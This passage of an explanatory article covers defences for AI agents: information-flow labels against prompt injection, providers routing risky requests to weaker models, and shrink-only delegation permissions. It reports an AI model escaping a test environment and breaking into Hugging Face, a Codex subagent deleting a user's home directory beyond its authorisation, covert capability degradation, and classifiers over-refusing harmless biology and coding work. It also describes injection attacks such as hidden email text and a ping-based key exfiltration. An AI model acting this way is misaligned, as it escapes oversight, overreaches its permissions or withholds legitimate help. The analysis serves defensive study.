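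FIDES also doesn't meet the noninterference standard, because it controls where data goes directly but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls. If the agent contacts the bank only when the numbers match, anyone who can see the call learns the result of the comparison. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference would forbid almost any outside call after the agent has read something secret.

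### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues paired each AgentDojo task with every attack written for the same environment, and ran the tests with GPT-4o. The attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. Those 21 succeeded because, without the checks, the planner could open the hidden text and continue. With the checks switched on, no attack succeeded.

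But the ordinary agent also stopped every attack once it had the same checks. The hidden variables let FIDES complete more tasks under those checks. Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84 percent of its tasks without checks and 42 percent with them, while FIDES completed 50 percent with them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were intentional. In several banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

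In this test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but no company will know in advance which fields attackers will use. The tested policies didn't check the arguments of tool calls, and the planner didn't use yes-or-no outputs. Under those policies, the supplier's new account number could have gone to the bank inside a hidden variable. The test shows that FIDES prevents injected text from determining the agent's actions, but it provides little evidence about false values in an otherwise correct plan.

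*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a stricter policy that does cover arguments. Its planner writes a complete plan once, before any tool runs, and a checker traces the labels through it. If untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input, or would decide whether such a tool runs, the checker rejects the whole plan. The planner can't retry, so an attacker can't use rejections to steer it towards a plan that passes.

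With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded when the plan was fixed in advance. Adding the label checks reduced that to none, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53 to 29 percent. All four successful attacks were in the banking environment. Losing almost half of the completed tasks to prevent them seems like a poor trade overall, but a company might well accept it for payments and refuse it for calendar entries.

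SPA also handles agents that keep data between requests. An agent might fetch a forged invoice on Monday and be told on Tuesday, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." SPA stores the invoice with its label and shows later planners only a description of it, so its text can't influence Tuesday's plan and the account number is still marked untrusted when the agent tries to pay. To test this, Girrens and Wang split each AgentDojo task into several requests. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result 90 percent of the time with label checks on. Their attacks weren't designed to lie dormant, so the security of the memory remains largely untested.

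### Asking people less often

An agent without these defences usually needs a person's approval before it does anything important. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing completion rates is unfair to FIDES, because the ordinary agent's score assumes unlimited human help. They count approvals instead, and present Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies in advance. Before opening a hidden variable, the planner has to state why it needs the contents and which calls it will make afterwards.

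These are the results on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The approvals are totals over all the tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every important call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels, approval if a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

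With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals where FIDES needed 36.8, and completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 percent against 75.7.

Some of the reduction in approval requests comes from letting a person endorse data instead of approving each tool call. If a harmless email lists ten things to do, the agent can ask once whether to trust the email instead of asking ten times whether to act. Endorsing the supplier's whole email would be a mistake, because an employee who only glances at it would also endorse the white text hidden on the white background. The accountant should endorse only the account number, and only after the phone call.

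Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person who sees a malicious call will reject it. This is optimistic, since Anthropic's paid testers stopped fewer than one in seven of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. The testers' result also strengthens the case for Prudentia, because people who get fewer requests may read them more carefully. On WASP, a second benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the site and model. The user's tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which don't require the agent to read what strangers wrote.

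### Recovering from a blocked call

When FIDES blocks a call, the planner gets an error message and has to find another way on its own. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), the system works out which permitted steps would unblock the call. Depending on the rule, the agent may have to complete a required step first, run the data through an approved cleaning program, or get approval for that one call from an authorized person or program.

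APPA can also avoid the problem by starting a temporary copy of the agent, called a child branch, to read the untrusted text. The child inherits the parent's label, and its own label drops as it reads. It can return its findings in a format the parent set beforehand, such as a ticket number and one of four severity levels, and the system then discards the rest of the child's context. This lets a single agent set up a quarantine whenever it needs one. The child may still return a false value that fits the format, so the owner must decide whether to trust it.

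APPA checks a call against the label the agent would have after the call. For example, a tool might read a confidential ledger and email it to an outsider in a single call. Before the call, the agent has read nothing secret, so a check of its current label would allow the email. APPA adds the ledger's label before checking, so it blocks the call.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models on a public benchmark of 24 tasks and on 20 business tasks of their own. None of the attacks in 1,320 runs succeeded, and APPA completed 64 to 91 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. Blocking was enough to stop the attacks, and the recovery features helped the agent complete more tasks. One model's completion rate on the business tasks fell to 35 percent without the suggested remedies and to 56.5 percent without child branches, but still no attack succeeded.

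The runs repeat only 44 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than their total suggests. The study's comparison with FIDES is weaker still, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out rules that the business tasks tested, such as exact recipients and sending something only once. They skipped AgentDojo because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence. If so, a score of zero on AgentDojo with a current model is no longer much evidence about the system around the model.

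### What the designs take for granted

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trustworthy, and that only outside data is hostile. If a user pastes the supplier's email into the request, the thief's text therefore gets the highest integrity label. The guarantees also don't cover ordinary mistakes. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts but not the descriptions, so it treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. The rules allowed this because the planner had seen only trusted data.

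Someone also has to label the tools correctly, which is easy to get wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out but let `ping`, which tests a network connection, run without approval. Hidden instructions in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them, and the lookup of that address delivered the keys to the attacker. An information-flow system that mislabeled `ping` in the same way would have allowed the same leak.

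A malicious tool can attack the planner even earlier, through the description the planner reads to learn what the tool does. SPA has a mode that hides these descriptions and lets the planner invent the tools it needs, which the system then matches to real ones. In about three quarters of the runs, the matching failed, so the system took no action.

### When one label covers everything

The main objection to these systems is that a label on a whole context soon becomes too restrictive, as it did for the dictionary in ADEPT-50. A language model mixes all its inputs, so it is safest to assume that each input affected each output.

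In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents can slow the spread of sensitive labels. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and let labels spread whenever one agent passed its results to another. They then measured the share of calls that ended up under a sensitive label. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, that share was about 5 percentage points higher in a star, where a central planner relays everything, than with direct connections between agents. In a ring, it was about 3 points higher than with direct connections.

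Direct connections help because no intermediary picks up labels from data it only relays, but the owner has to monitor every connection. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, and 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents also helped. No arrangement completely stopped labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. The simulation contained no language models, and its agents remembered everything and could never lower a label, so it is close to the worst case. In FIDES, a planner at the centre of the star can pass on a variable without reading it, so the planner's own label doesn't change.

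Another approach is to find out which inputs affected an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this from the model itself. In a test with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9 percent of runs. That may be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters. For payments, the method replaces a guarantee with an estimate, and its error rate of one in 26 is far above the threshold of one in 4,800 worked out earlier.

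Labels can also replace the coarser restrictions in Willison's design. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the quarantined agent keep its tools, because its label blocks dangerous calls once it has read untrusted text. The agent could still look up a postcode. In *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a separate verifier can raise or lower labels and logs its reasons. An agent's trust level can also rise when a Beta score of its recent behaviour, weighted by the sensitivity of the information it handled, passes a threshold such as 0.98.

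### Private data and a stronger remote model

A company's local model can read a confidential contract but may not be good enough to give advice on it. In that case, it can write a query that leaves out the private details, send it to a stronger remote model, and combine the answer with those details.

PAPILLON (2024) was an early system of this kind. Its developers tested it on real chat requests that contained personal information. The best version kept answer quality high for 85.5 percent of requests, while 7.5 percent of the personal details still reached the remote model. That is a large improvement on sending everything, but because the figure is an average, it can include a few requests where the only detail that mattered was leaked.

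Later systems include PRISM, which doesn't send every request to the cloud, and PAAC, which uses placeholders to protect privacy. The placeholders let a strong planner arrange data it can't see, as FIDES's variables do to protect integrity. They work when the remote model needs only the form of a problem, as in a subtraction, but legal advice depends on the facts.

Suppose the company asks, "A supplier has missed two deliveries and we think it is insolvent. May we withhold 48,000 euros?" The query contains no names, but the provider knows whose account it came from, so it learns that this company suspects one of its suppliers of being insolvent. That suspicion is confidential, but the question depends on it, so no cleaning program can remove it without changing the answer.

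The remaining details may also identify the supplier. Say 20,000 firms in the country could be meant, and the query mentions that the supplier makes hydraulic pumps (one firm in 100), is based in Graz (one in 20) and has changed banks this month (one in 10). If these traits are independent, the expected number of firms that fit is

$$20{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{10} = 1.$$

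A filter that looks for names and account numbers would pass all three details. (A provider can also combine details from several queries, even if each query is vague.)

The local model can reduce the leak by sending a more general question. A question such as "What should a company check before it accepts a supplier's new bank details?" reveals little, because any careful company might ask it, and the local model can apply the resulting checklist to the contract itself. This works if applying the answer is easier than finding it. If the company needs to know what one unusual clause means, the query has to include the clause, so the company must either disclose it or accept a weaker answer from the local model.

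The local model shouldn't be the only judge of what leaves the server. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied personal assistants that hold private records and deal with outsiders. An assistant that refuses a direct request for someone's diagnosis may write the same diagnosis into a shared document when a colleague asks it to fill in its section. If an attacker mixes true and invented records and asks the assistant to tidy the list, it can also reveal the true ones by declining to delete them.

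Their defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every write or share in a program outside the model's conversation. The shared-document trick extracted 52.2 percent of the private items without FlowSeal and 0.5 percent with it. Across all eight kinds of attack, leakage ranged from 0 to 3.3 percent. The assistants completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent under the best alternative. The tests didn't involve a local model writing queries for a remote one, but a company could put the same kind of check on the connection to the cloud. FlowSeal still uses a separate language model to compare outgoing text with the protected records. That model might catch a query that paraphrases the contract, but the question about the insolvent supplier would be harder to catch if no record mentions the suspicion.

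## Sending risky requests to a less capable model

A company that shields its planner from a supplier's email assumes that its own employee means well, but the provider of a public model can't assume that about its users. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell models good enough at cybersecurity and biology to help an attacker, who may be a paying customer, so both companies send some requests to weaker models. Anthropic's system, built for its Claude Fable models, is the more extensive.

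Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, but adds classifiers that can stop it from answering. Most blocked requests go to an Opus model, from the tier below.

### What happens to a flagged request

The classifiers check every request and, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, read everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and data from connected services. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a fallback. If the supplier in the invoice job sold reagents to virology laboratories, its product list alone might move the office agent to a weaker model. Claude Code's permission checker ignores tool output, but the Fable classifiers read it because the dangerous subjects they look for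 can appear anywhere in the conversation.

Three subjects lead to a fallback. One is offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware or exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). Another is dual-use biology and chemistry, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology, toxicology and drug design. The last is a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing the chips they run on. The Opus models have classifiers too, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains, so the fallbacks form a ladder:

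| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier model development | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Opus 4.8 has safeguards of its own, so a request can fall back and then fail there as well.

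When a request is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice, Opus reruns the request in the same conversation, and a label names the model that answered. The conversation then stays on Opus. The user can switch back, but the flagged text is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback unless the user edits it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to reword it or send it to the weaker model.

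Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, rather than sending them to a less capable model. These attempts are a form of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent suspected distillation to Opus 4.8. It probably changed this because Opus's reasoning is also worth copying, so using the weaker model gave no protection.

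Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal when a request is flagged, unless they have set up a fallback. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn them to include the fallback setting in every request, since a retry button or a subagent may build its own requests and omit it. When several agents share a job, only the one whose request was flagged moves to Opus, the weaker model. This amounts to routing by subtask, since Fable can run a large project while a single subagent with a virology question continues on Opus.

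The switch is less visible to developers than to users of Anthropic's apps. If a classifier acts before Fable has produced any text, a streamed reply starts with text from Opus, and later turns that go straight to Opus carry no marker. The reliable way to detect the switch is to check the usage record attached to each response, which lists the models that ran. A developer's customers learn of the switch only if the developer checks that record and tells them.

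Anthropic does not charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before any output. It does charge for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, partly to deter coordinated attacks, and it chose these categories because they had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. At launch, blocks before any output were free in every category. Anthropic charges separately for the answer from Opus, at Opus's rates. Opus also has to process the whole conversation afresh, which for 100,000 tokens would normally cost at least as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens. Under the launch rules that Bricken and colleagues describe, a credit reduced this to the price of 10,000 ordinary input tokens.

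### Harmless requests blocked on purpose

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but the rate depends on the kind of work a user does. Somebody who writes marketing copy may never see a fallback, while a biologist in June would have seen them constantly because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology.

*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes running into this on the first day. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used genomics program that measures gene activity. He wanted to translate it from one programming language to another, and wrote detailed instructions for the port and its tests. Although the job was software engineering, Fable's safeguards immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8.

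Anthropic attributes such cases to a safety margin. Biology requests range from clearly harmless, through dual-use research, to clearly harmful. A classifier that drew its line where dual-use research begins would let some dangerous requests through, because it can't place every request precisely and a skilled attacker disguises dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic therefore put the line well inside the harmless range and accepted that the classifier would block requests that were almost certainly innocent. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold Fable from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

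On August 7, 2026, Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests that trigger a fallback to a less capable model. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, study biology or treat patients.

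The improvement did much less for professional researchers. Anthropic counts a fallback as a false positive only if the request was outside the subjects it means to block, and those subjects include dual-use research. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist doing similar work today would still get Opus 5 and would consider that a false positive, although the classifier would have worked correctly by Anthropic's definition. Readers also can't calculate a new share of sessions from the 85 percent figure, because Anthropic did not break the launch figure down by subject.

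US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable three days after its release. Anthropic restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier, and acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research, and tells security specialists to expect high fallback rates.

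### OpenAI's changing arrangements

OpenAI had started earlier, in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity. Notices of the switch appeared first in a test version of Codex's command-line program, with the other versions to follow.

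These checks applied to accounts, so security researchers whose work resembled an attack could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex, even for requests unrelated to security, until they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

OpenAI has done so only in part. By June 2026, with GPT-5.6, it had replaced the automatic switch in Codex with an extra check that could delay an answer. If the answer passes, the user gets it from the model they chose. If it fails, they see a message that the content can't be shown. While they wait, they can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't go through this check. OpenAI promises not to switch models silently through this control. But an account that sends many risky requests in a short time can face the extra check on every request, and activity in Codex was to count in ChatGPT too.

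Developers using the API have no fallback model. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* provides for error messages and temporary suspensions once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a developer gives each customer a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the customer involved, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, the developer's whole organisation may lose access.

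An account's history can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days. But restricting an account on suspicion also affects unrelated work. For example, a penetration tester, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, might wait longer for a translation in the afternoon because they wrote an exploit that morning.

### When the flagged request goes to a stronger model

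ChatGPT's distress routing, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, runs the other way, because nobody suspects these users of wanting to hurt others.

A false positive also has a different effect in distress routing. A novelist whose dialogue is mistaken for a cry for help gets a slower and perhaps more cautious answer, while a biologist whose homework is mistaken for weapons research gets an answer from a less capable model. OpenAI disclosed its distress routing less openly than Anthropic discloses its fallbacks. OpenAI's Nick Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Some users had chosen a particular model for its manner, and they could find an unannounced change unwelcome even if the new model was better.

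A provider that ran both kinds of router would need a rule for messages that trigger both. Someone in distress who asks about a poison needs the most careful model available, but a toxicology classifier would send the question to a weaker one. The careful model could handle the conversation and withhold the chemical details. The router would then have to control how a model treats the person separately from how much it tells them.

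### Verified users

It is often impossible to tell from the text of a request whether it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to fix the flaws or from a thief who has stolen the code. The provider can try to resolve the uncertainty by finding out who is asking.

OpenAI's programme began by letting individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a whole team. Access has since become more specific, and an approval called Daybreak Blue covers a particular person or service using a particular model in a particular project. Daybreak Red, for specialist models, requires separate approval. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable security model, is rated Critical, the level above High. Developers must also register the network addresses they will use it from.

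Anthropic runs one programme for security and one for the life sciences. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so approval for Mythos removes restrictions without changing the model's abilities. The security programme has three tiers of access. Applicants describe their organisation and work and attest to the security controls that their tier requires. Individuals, such as independent researchers, can get only the lowest-risk "Defense" access. Approved life-science organisations get models with more permissive safeguards for biology.

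In multilevel security terms, these programmes give the user a clearance. They make routing easier, because the same request for an exploit can be treated as routine from a vetted security firm and as risky from an anonymous account. But an identity check establishes who someone is and gives only weak evidence of what they intend. The intelligence employee in Ross Anderson's example, who sold keys in an airport toilet, had passed far stricter vetting. A criminal can also steal a verified account and benefit from its relaxed safeguards.

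OpenAI therefore tells developers with approved access to compare each sensitive action with the agreed scope of the work, and to stop if the reviewer is unavailable. Permission to use a model to attack test systems doesn't extend to every system the agent can reach.

### Why a weaker answer can be better than a refusal

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a request Graham Helton made to Claude Code in April 2026, before Fable existed. He asked it to look for interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, scripts that a version-control program runs automatically, and got only an error message about violating the usage policy. With a fallback, a weaker model might have answered, and its answer to a question like this would probably have been just as good. Patro had already translated several other programs with Opus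 models, and those projects "went fairly smoothly".

A fallback also makes a wide safety margin tolerable. If every false positive had led to a refusal, Anthropic would have had to refuse its biology users' requests in June or wait for a better classifier.

Whether the trade is right depends on what the weaker model gives an attacker. Suppose a share *q* of flagged requests is malicious. Let *B* be the value of a weaker answer to a harmless user who would otherwise get a refusal, and *H* the average harm that the weaker answer does in a malicious user's hands. Fallback is better than refusal when

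$$(1-q)\,B > q\,H, \quad \text{or} \quad H < \frac{1-q}{q}\,B.$$

With about 105 false alarms for every real catch, as in the earlier example, fallback is the better choice only if *H* is less than 105 times *B*. If the weaker answer saves an innocent user 10 euros' worth of work, it can add up to about 1,050 euros of expected harm in the malicious case. A crude phishing email falls well below that limit, but even a one in a million chance of a biological weapon causing a billion euros of damage comes to 1,000 euros. For biological weapons, the weaker model therefore has to be close to useless for the dangerous task, or refuse it.

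Anthropic maintains that sending high-risk requests to Opus 4.8 is safe. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the model as lacking the reasoning ability to complete them. That can't be the whole defence in cybersecurity, because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and Anthropic vets the people who want them relaxed, and neither measure would be needed if the model had no dangerous abilities.

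The published tests don't measure how far an attacker would get if Opus 4.8 took over the flagged requests. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks. But in that test, the system refused flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The result is evidence only that the classifiers recognise open requests for attacks.

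Bricken and colleagues explain that when the classifier blocks an answer partway through, the user keeps what Fable has already written and Opus continues from there. An attacker therefore still gets the beginning of the stronger model's answer, which may contain the plan. How much this matters depends on how early the classifier acts.

The choice of fallback model also needs revising as models improve. On a test of protein design, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1, so sending Fable's flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 would protect very little, at least for that kind of task. Anthropic instead uses the older Opus 5, which it judges too weak at long, novel research projects to pose the same danger. In cybersecurity, people who choose Fable 5.2 fall back to Opus 4.8, which was already the second-best model in June. Each improvement to the top model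 widens the gap between it and the fallback, so a false positive loses the user more capability even if false positives become no more frequent.

But a provider could reasonably move the fallback up a tier as the models that anyone can download become more capable. Anthropic worries about uplift, which means help that an attacker couldn't get from other sources, and an older Opus provides less of it when attackers can download more capable models.

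### Defenders who can't wait

Security teams complain that the restrictions hinder them but not attackers. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security company Cisco Talos, is named after this problem. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that users can download and run themselves).

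Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep another model ready that won't. A defender who follows this advice sends a refused request to a less restricted model to get it handled at all, which is the opposite of a provider sending a risky request to a weaker model for safety. The advice makes sense for an emergency, but once the customer leaves, the provider's classifier no longer has any influence over the work, and the replacement model may have no safeguards.

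The Hugging Face case involved a refusal, so a working fallback might have helped. The fallback might also have failed, because analysing an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out, and the weaker model's classifier could have blocked the request too. If Bianco is right that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, the restrictions are also less effective against attackers.

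Both companies answer such complaints mainly with their access programmes and promises of more precise classifiers. Approval for the programmes takes time, so a team has to apply before an emergency. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits for defensive security work, and Anthropic committed $35 million for open-source software in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

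### Testing a model that changes identity

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collects reports from June by independent testers who couldn't say exactly what they were measuring. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found that Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. Vals AI, another testing company, saw refusals nearly 100 percent of the time on biology and cybersecurity questions. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

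The way Vals AI scored fallbacks could greatly change a model's result. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When Vals AI counted the flagged questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56 percent and the rank to 94th. Fable 5's overall index score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, because few of the other tasks triggered a classifier.

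The higher GPQA score includes answers from Opus, and the lower one counts questions that Fable never got to answer, so neither measures the underlying model. The higher score is useful to someone who will use the app with fallback on, and the lower one to someone whose product can't use a weaker model's answers. Both will go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts its classifiers, as it did for biology in August.

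The 30-day retention of prompts kept another tester away. ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to expose its private questions.

### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable's restrictions on AI development originally worked without any fallback or notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from the launch documents under which the model would still answer requests about building frontier language models, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic expected the restrictions to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

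Researchers objected within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden withdrawal of access appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic had argued that the restriction would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. A day after the launch, it apologised, said "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Flagged requests now fall back to Opus.

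The small share of traffic affected was a weak defence. Users who get a notice can reword the request, use another provider or apply for access, but users who get a deliberately poor answer may conclude that the idea was bad and abandon it. They also have no reason to report a false positive, so Anthropic would have lost the complaints it relies on to correct its classifiers. Because users couldn't tell which answers the limits had weakened, even those the classifier never flagged had some reason to doubt the model's work.

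Several critics objected mainly to secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* finds the visible filters for biology and security frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and mainly criticizes the hidden ones. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic can use its strongest model for AI research while limiting what others can do with it, which notifying users wouldn't change. He expects this to advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power.

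## Enforcing the choice with permissions and review

A router picks an executor once, but that executor may work for hours and hand parts of its subtask to other agents. If a trusted payment agent passes a payment to a cheap helper, the helper gets a job that the router would never have given it. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident of this kind from July 2026. A user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the accident to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorised.

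### Permissions that can only shrink

Chen and colleagues propose that the router limit every hand-off. When a parent agent starts a child, the router issues a token that lists the tools the child may use, its budget, its time limit and the scope of its task. The child may do only what both the token and its own policy allow. If the child delegates further, the next token can only be narrower. They haven't tested the idea, but they point to a gap it would fill in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw limits how many children an agent can start and how deep the chain can go, but a parent can't restrict which of a child's tools a particular task may use.

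Suppose a known supplier sends a bill for 380 euros, which is small enough for an agent to pay alone. The full agent hands it to a payment agent, which asks a helper to look up the account number:

| Agent | Its parent grants | Its own policy allows | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | Read this supplier's record, pay this supplier up to 380 euros, send mail | Read any record, pay existing suppliers up to 1,000 euros | Read this supplier's record, pay this supplier up to 380 euros |
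| Helper | Read this supplier's record | Read and change any record, send mail | Read this supplier's record |

If the helper goes wrong, it can report a false number, but it can't pay anyone, change the record or write to outsiders.

This works because the payment agent did not delegate its permission to make the payment. If it had passed all its permissions to a helper whose own policy also allowed payments, the intersection would have included the payment. The loss would still be at most 380 euros, but a less trusted executor would be making the payment. The subtask therefore has to keep its risk class when it is delegated, and the router has to approve each new executor as it approved the first.

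Budgets need an extra rule because an agent can start several children at once. If the payment agent has 380 euros and gives three children the same limit, each limit is valid, but together they allow 1,140 euros. The system has to reserve each child's share before the child starts, so that the shares plus whatever the parent keeps never exceed 380 euros.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also stay within its permissions but use them for the wrong person. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, a name from a 1988 note by Norm Hardy about a compiler that was allowed to write to a system directory. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and it overwrote the billing records, which the user couldn't have changed directly.

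A thief who emails the payment agent is in the same position as Hardy's user. If the agent may pay any account up to 1,000 euros, an email asking for 900 can succeed even though the thief has no access to the bank and the agent stays within its limit. Tying the permission to the request fixes this. A permission to pay 380 euros to one supplier is useless to a thief as long as the account number comes from the supplier record. An information-flow check can enforce that condition.

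Approvals can fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study of attacks on live agents, in which an agent rightly asked for confirmation before a drastic action but accepted it from someone other than its owner, who had no right to give it. OpenClaw makes this mistake easy because its tool rules distinguish only between the owner and everyone else, so a trusted colleague and a stranger get the same tools. Chen and colleagues propose that the router look up the caller's role before each tool call runs, since it has access to both the caller's identity and the model's choice of tool.

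### What the policy algebra guarantees

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, turn the shrink-only rule into mathematics. They describe each agent's position by a security profile *p* (from Low to Very High, where higher means stricter checks), a set of tools *T*, a set *D* of data and memory it may use, a budget *B*, a flag *h* for whether a person must approve, and a set *E* of things the system must log. When agent *a* calls agent *b*, the two positions combine into one:

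$$\begin{aligned} p &= \max(p_a, p_b), & B &= \min(B_a, B_b), & h &= h_a \vee h_b, \\ T &= T_a \cap T_b, & D &= D_a \cap D_b, & E &= E_a \cup E_b. \end{aligned}$$

The call runs under the stricter profile, with only the tools and data that both agents have and the smaller of their budgets. It needs approval if either agent's profile requires it, and the system logs everything that either profile requires. This is the same join used for the military labels, applied to permissions and duties. The full version of the profile has a seventh part, which makes an agent save usable work before its budget runs out.

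Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining two positions never adds authority or removes a duty, so an agent can't escape an approval requirement by delegating. They also prove that the result is the least restrictive position that satisfies both inputs. The proofs are short, because each of the six operations has these properties on its own. The harder problem is getting the facts right, and they separate it out:

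$$P(\text{unsafe action allowed}) \le P(\text{wrong facts}) + P(\text{unsafe action allowed} \mid \text{right facts})$$

The theorems cover only the last term. If somebody has registered the payment tool as read-only, the algebra will faithfully combine the wrong permissions.

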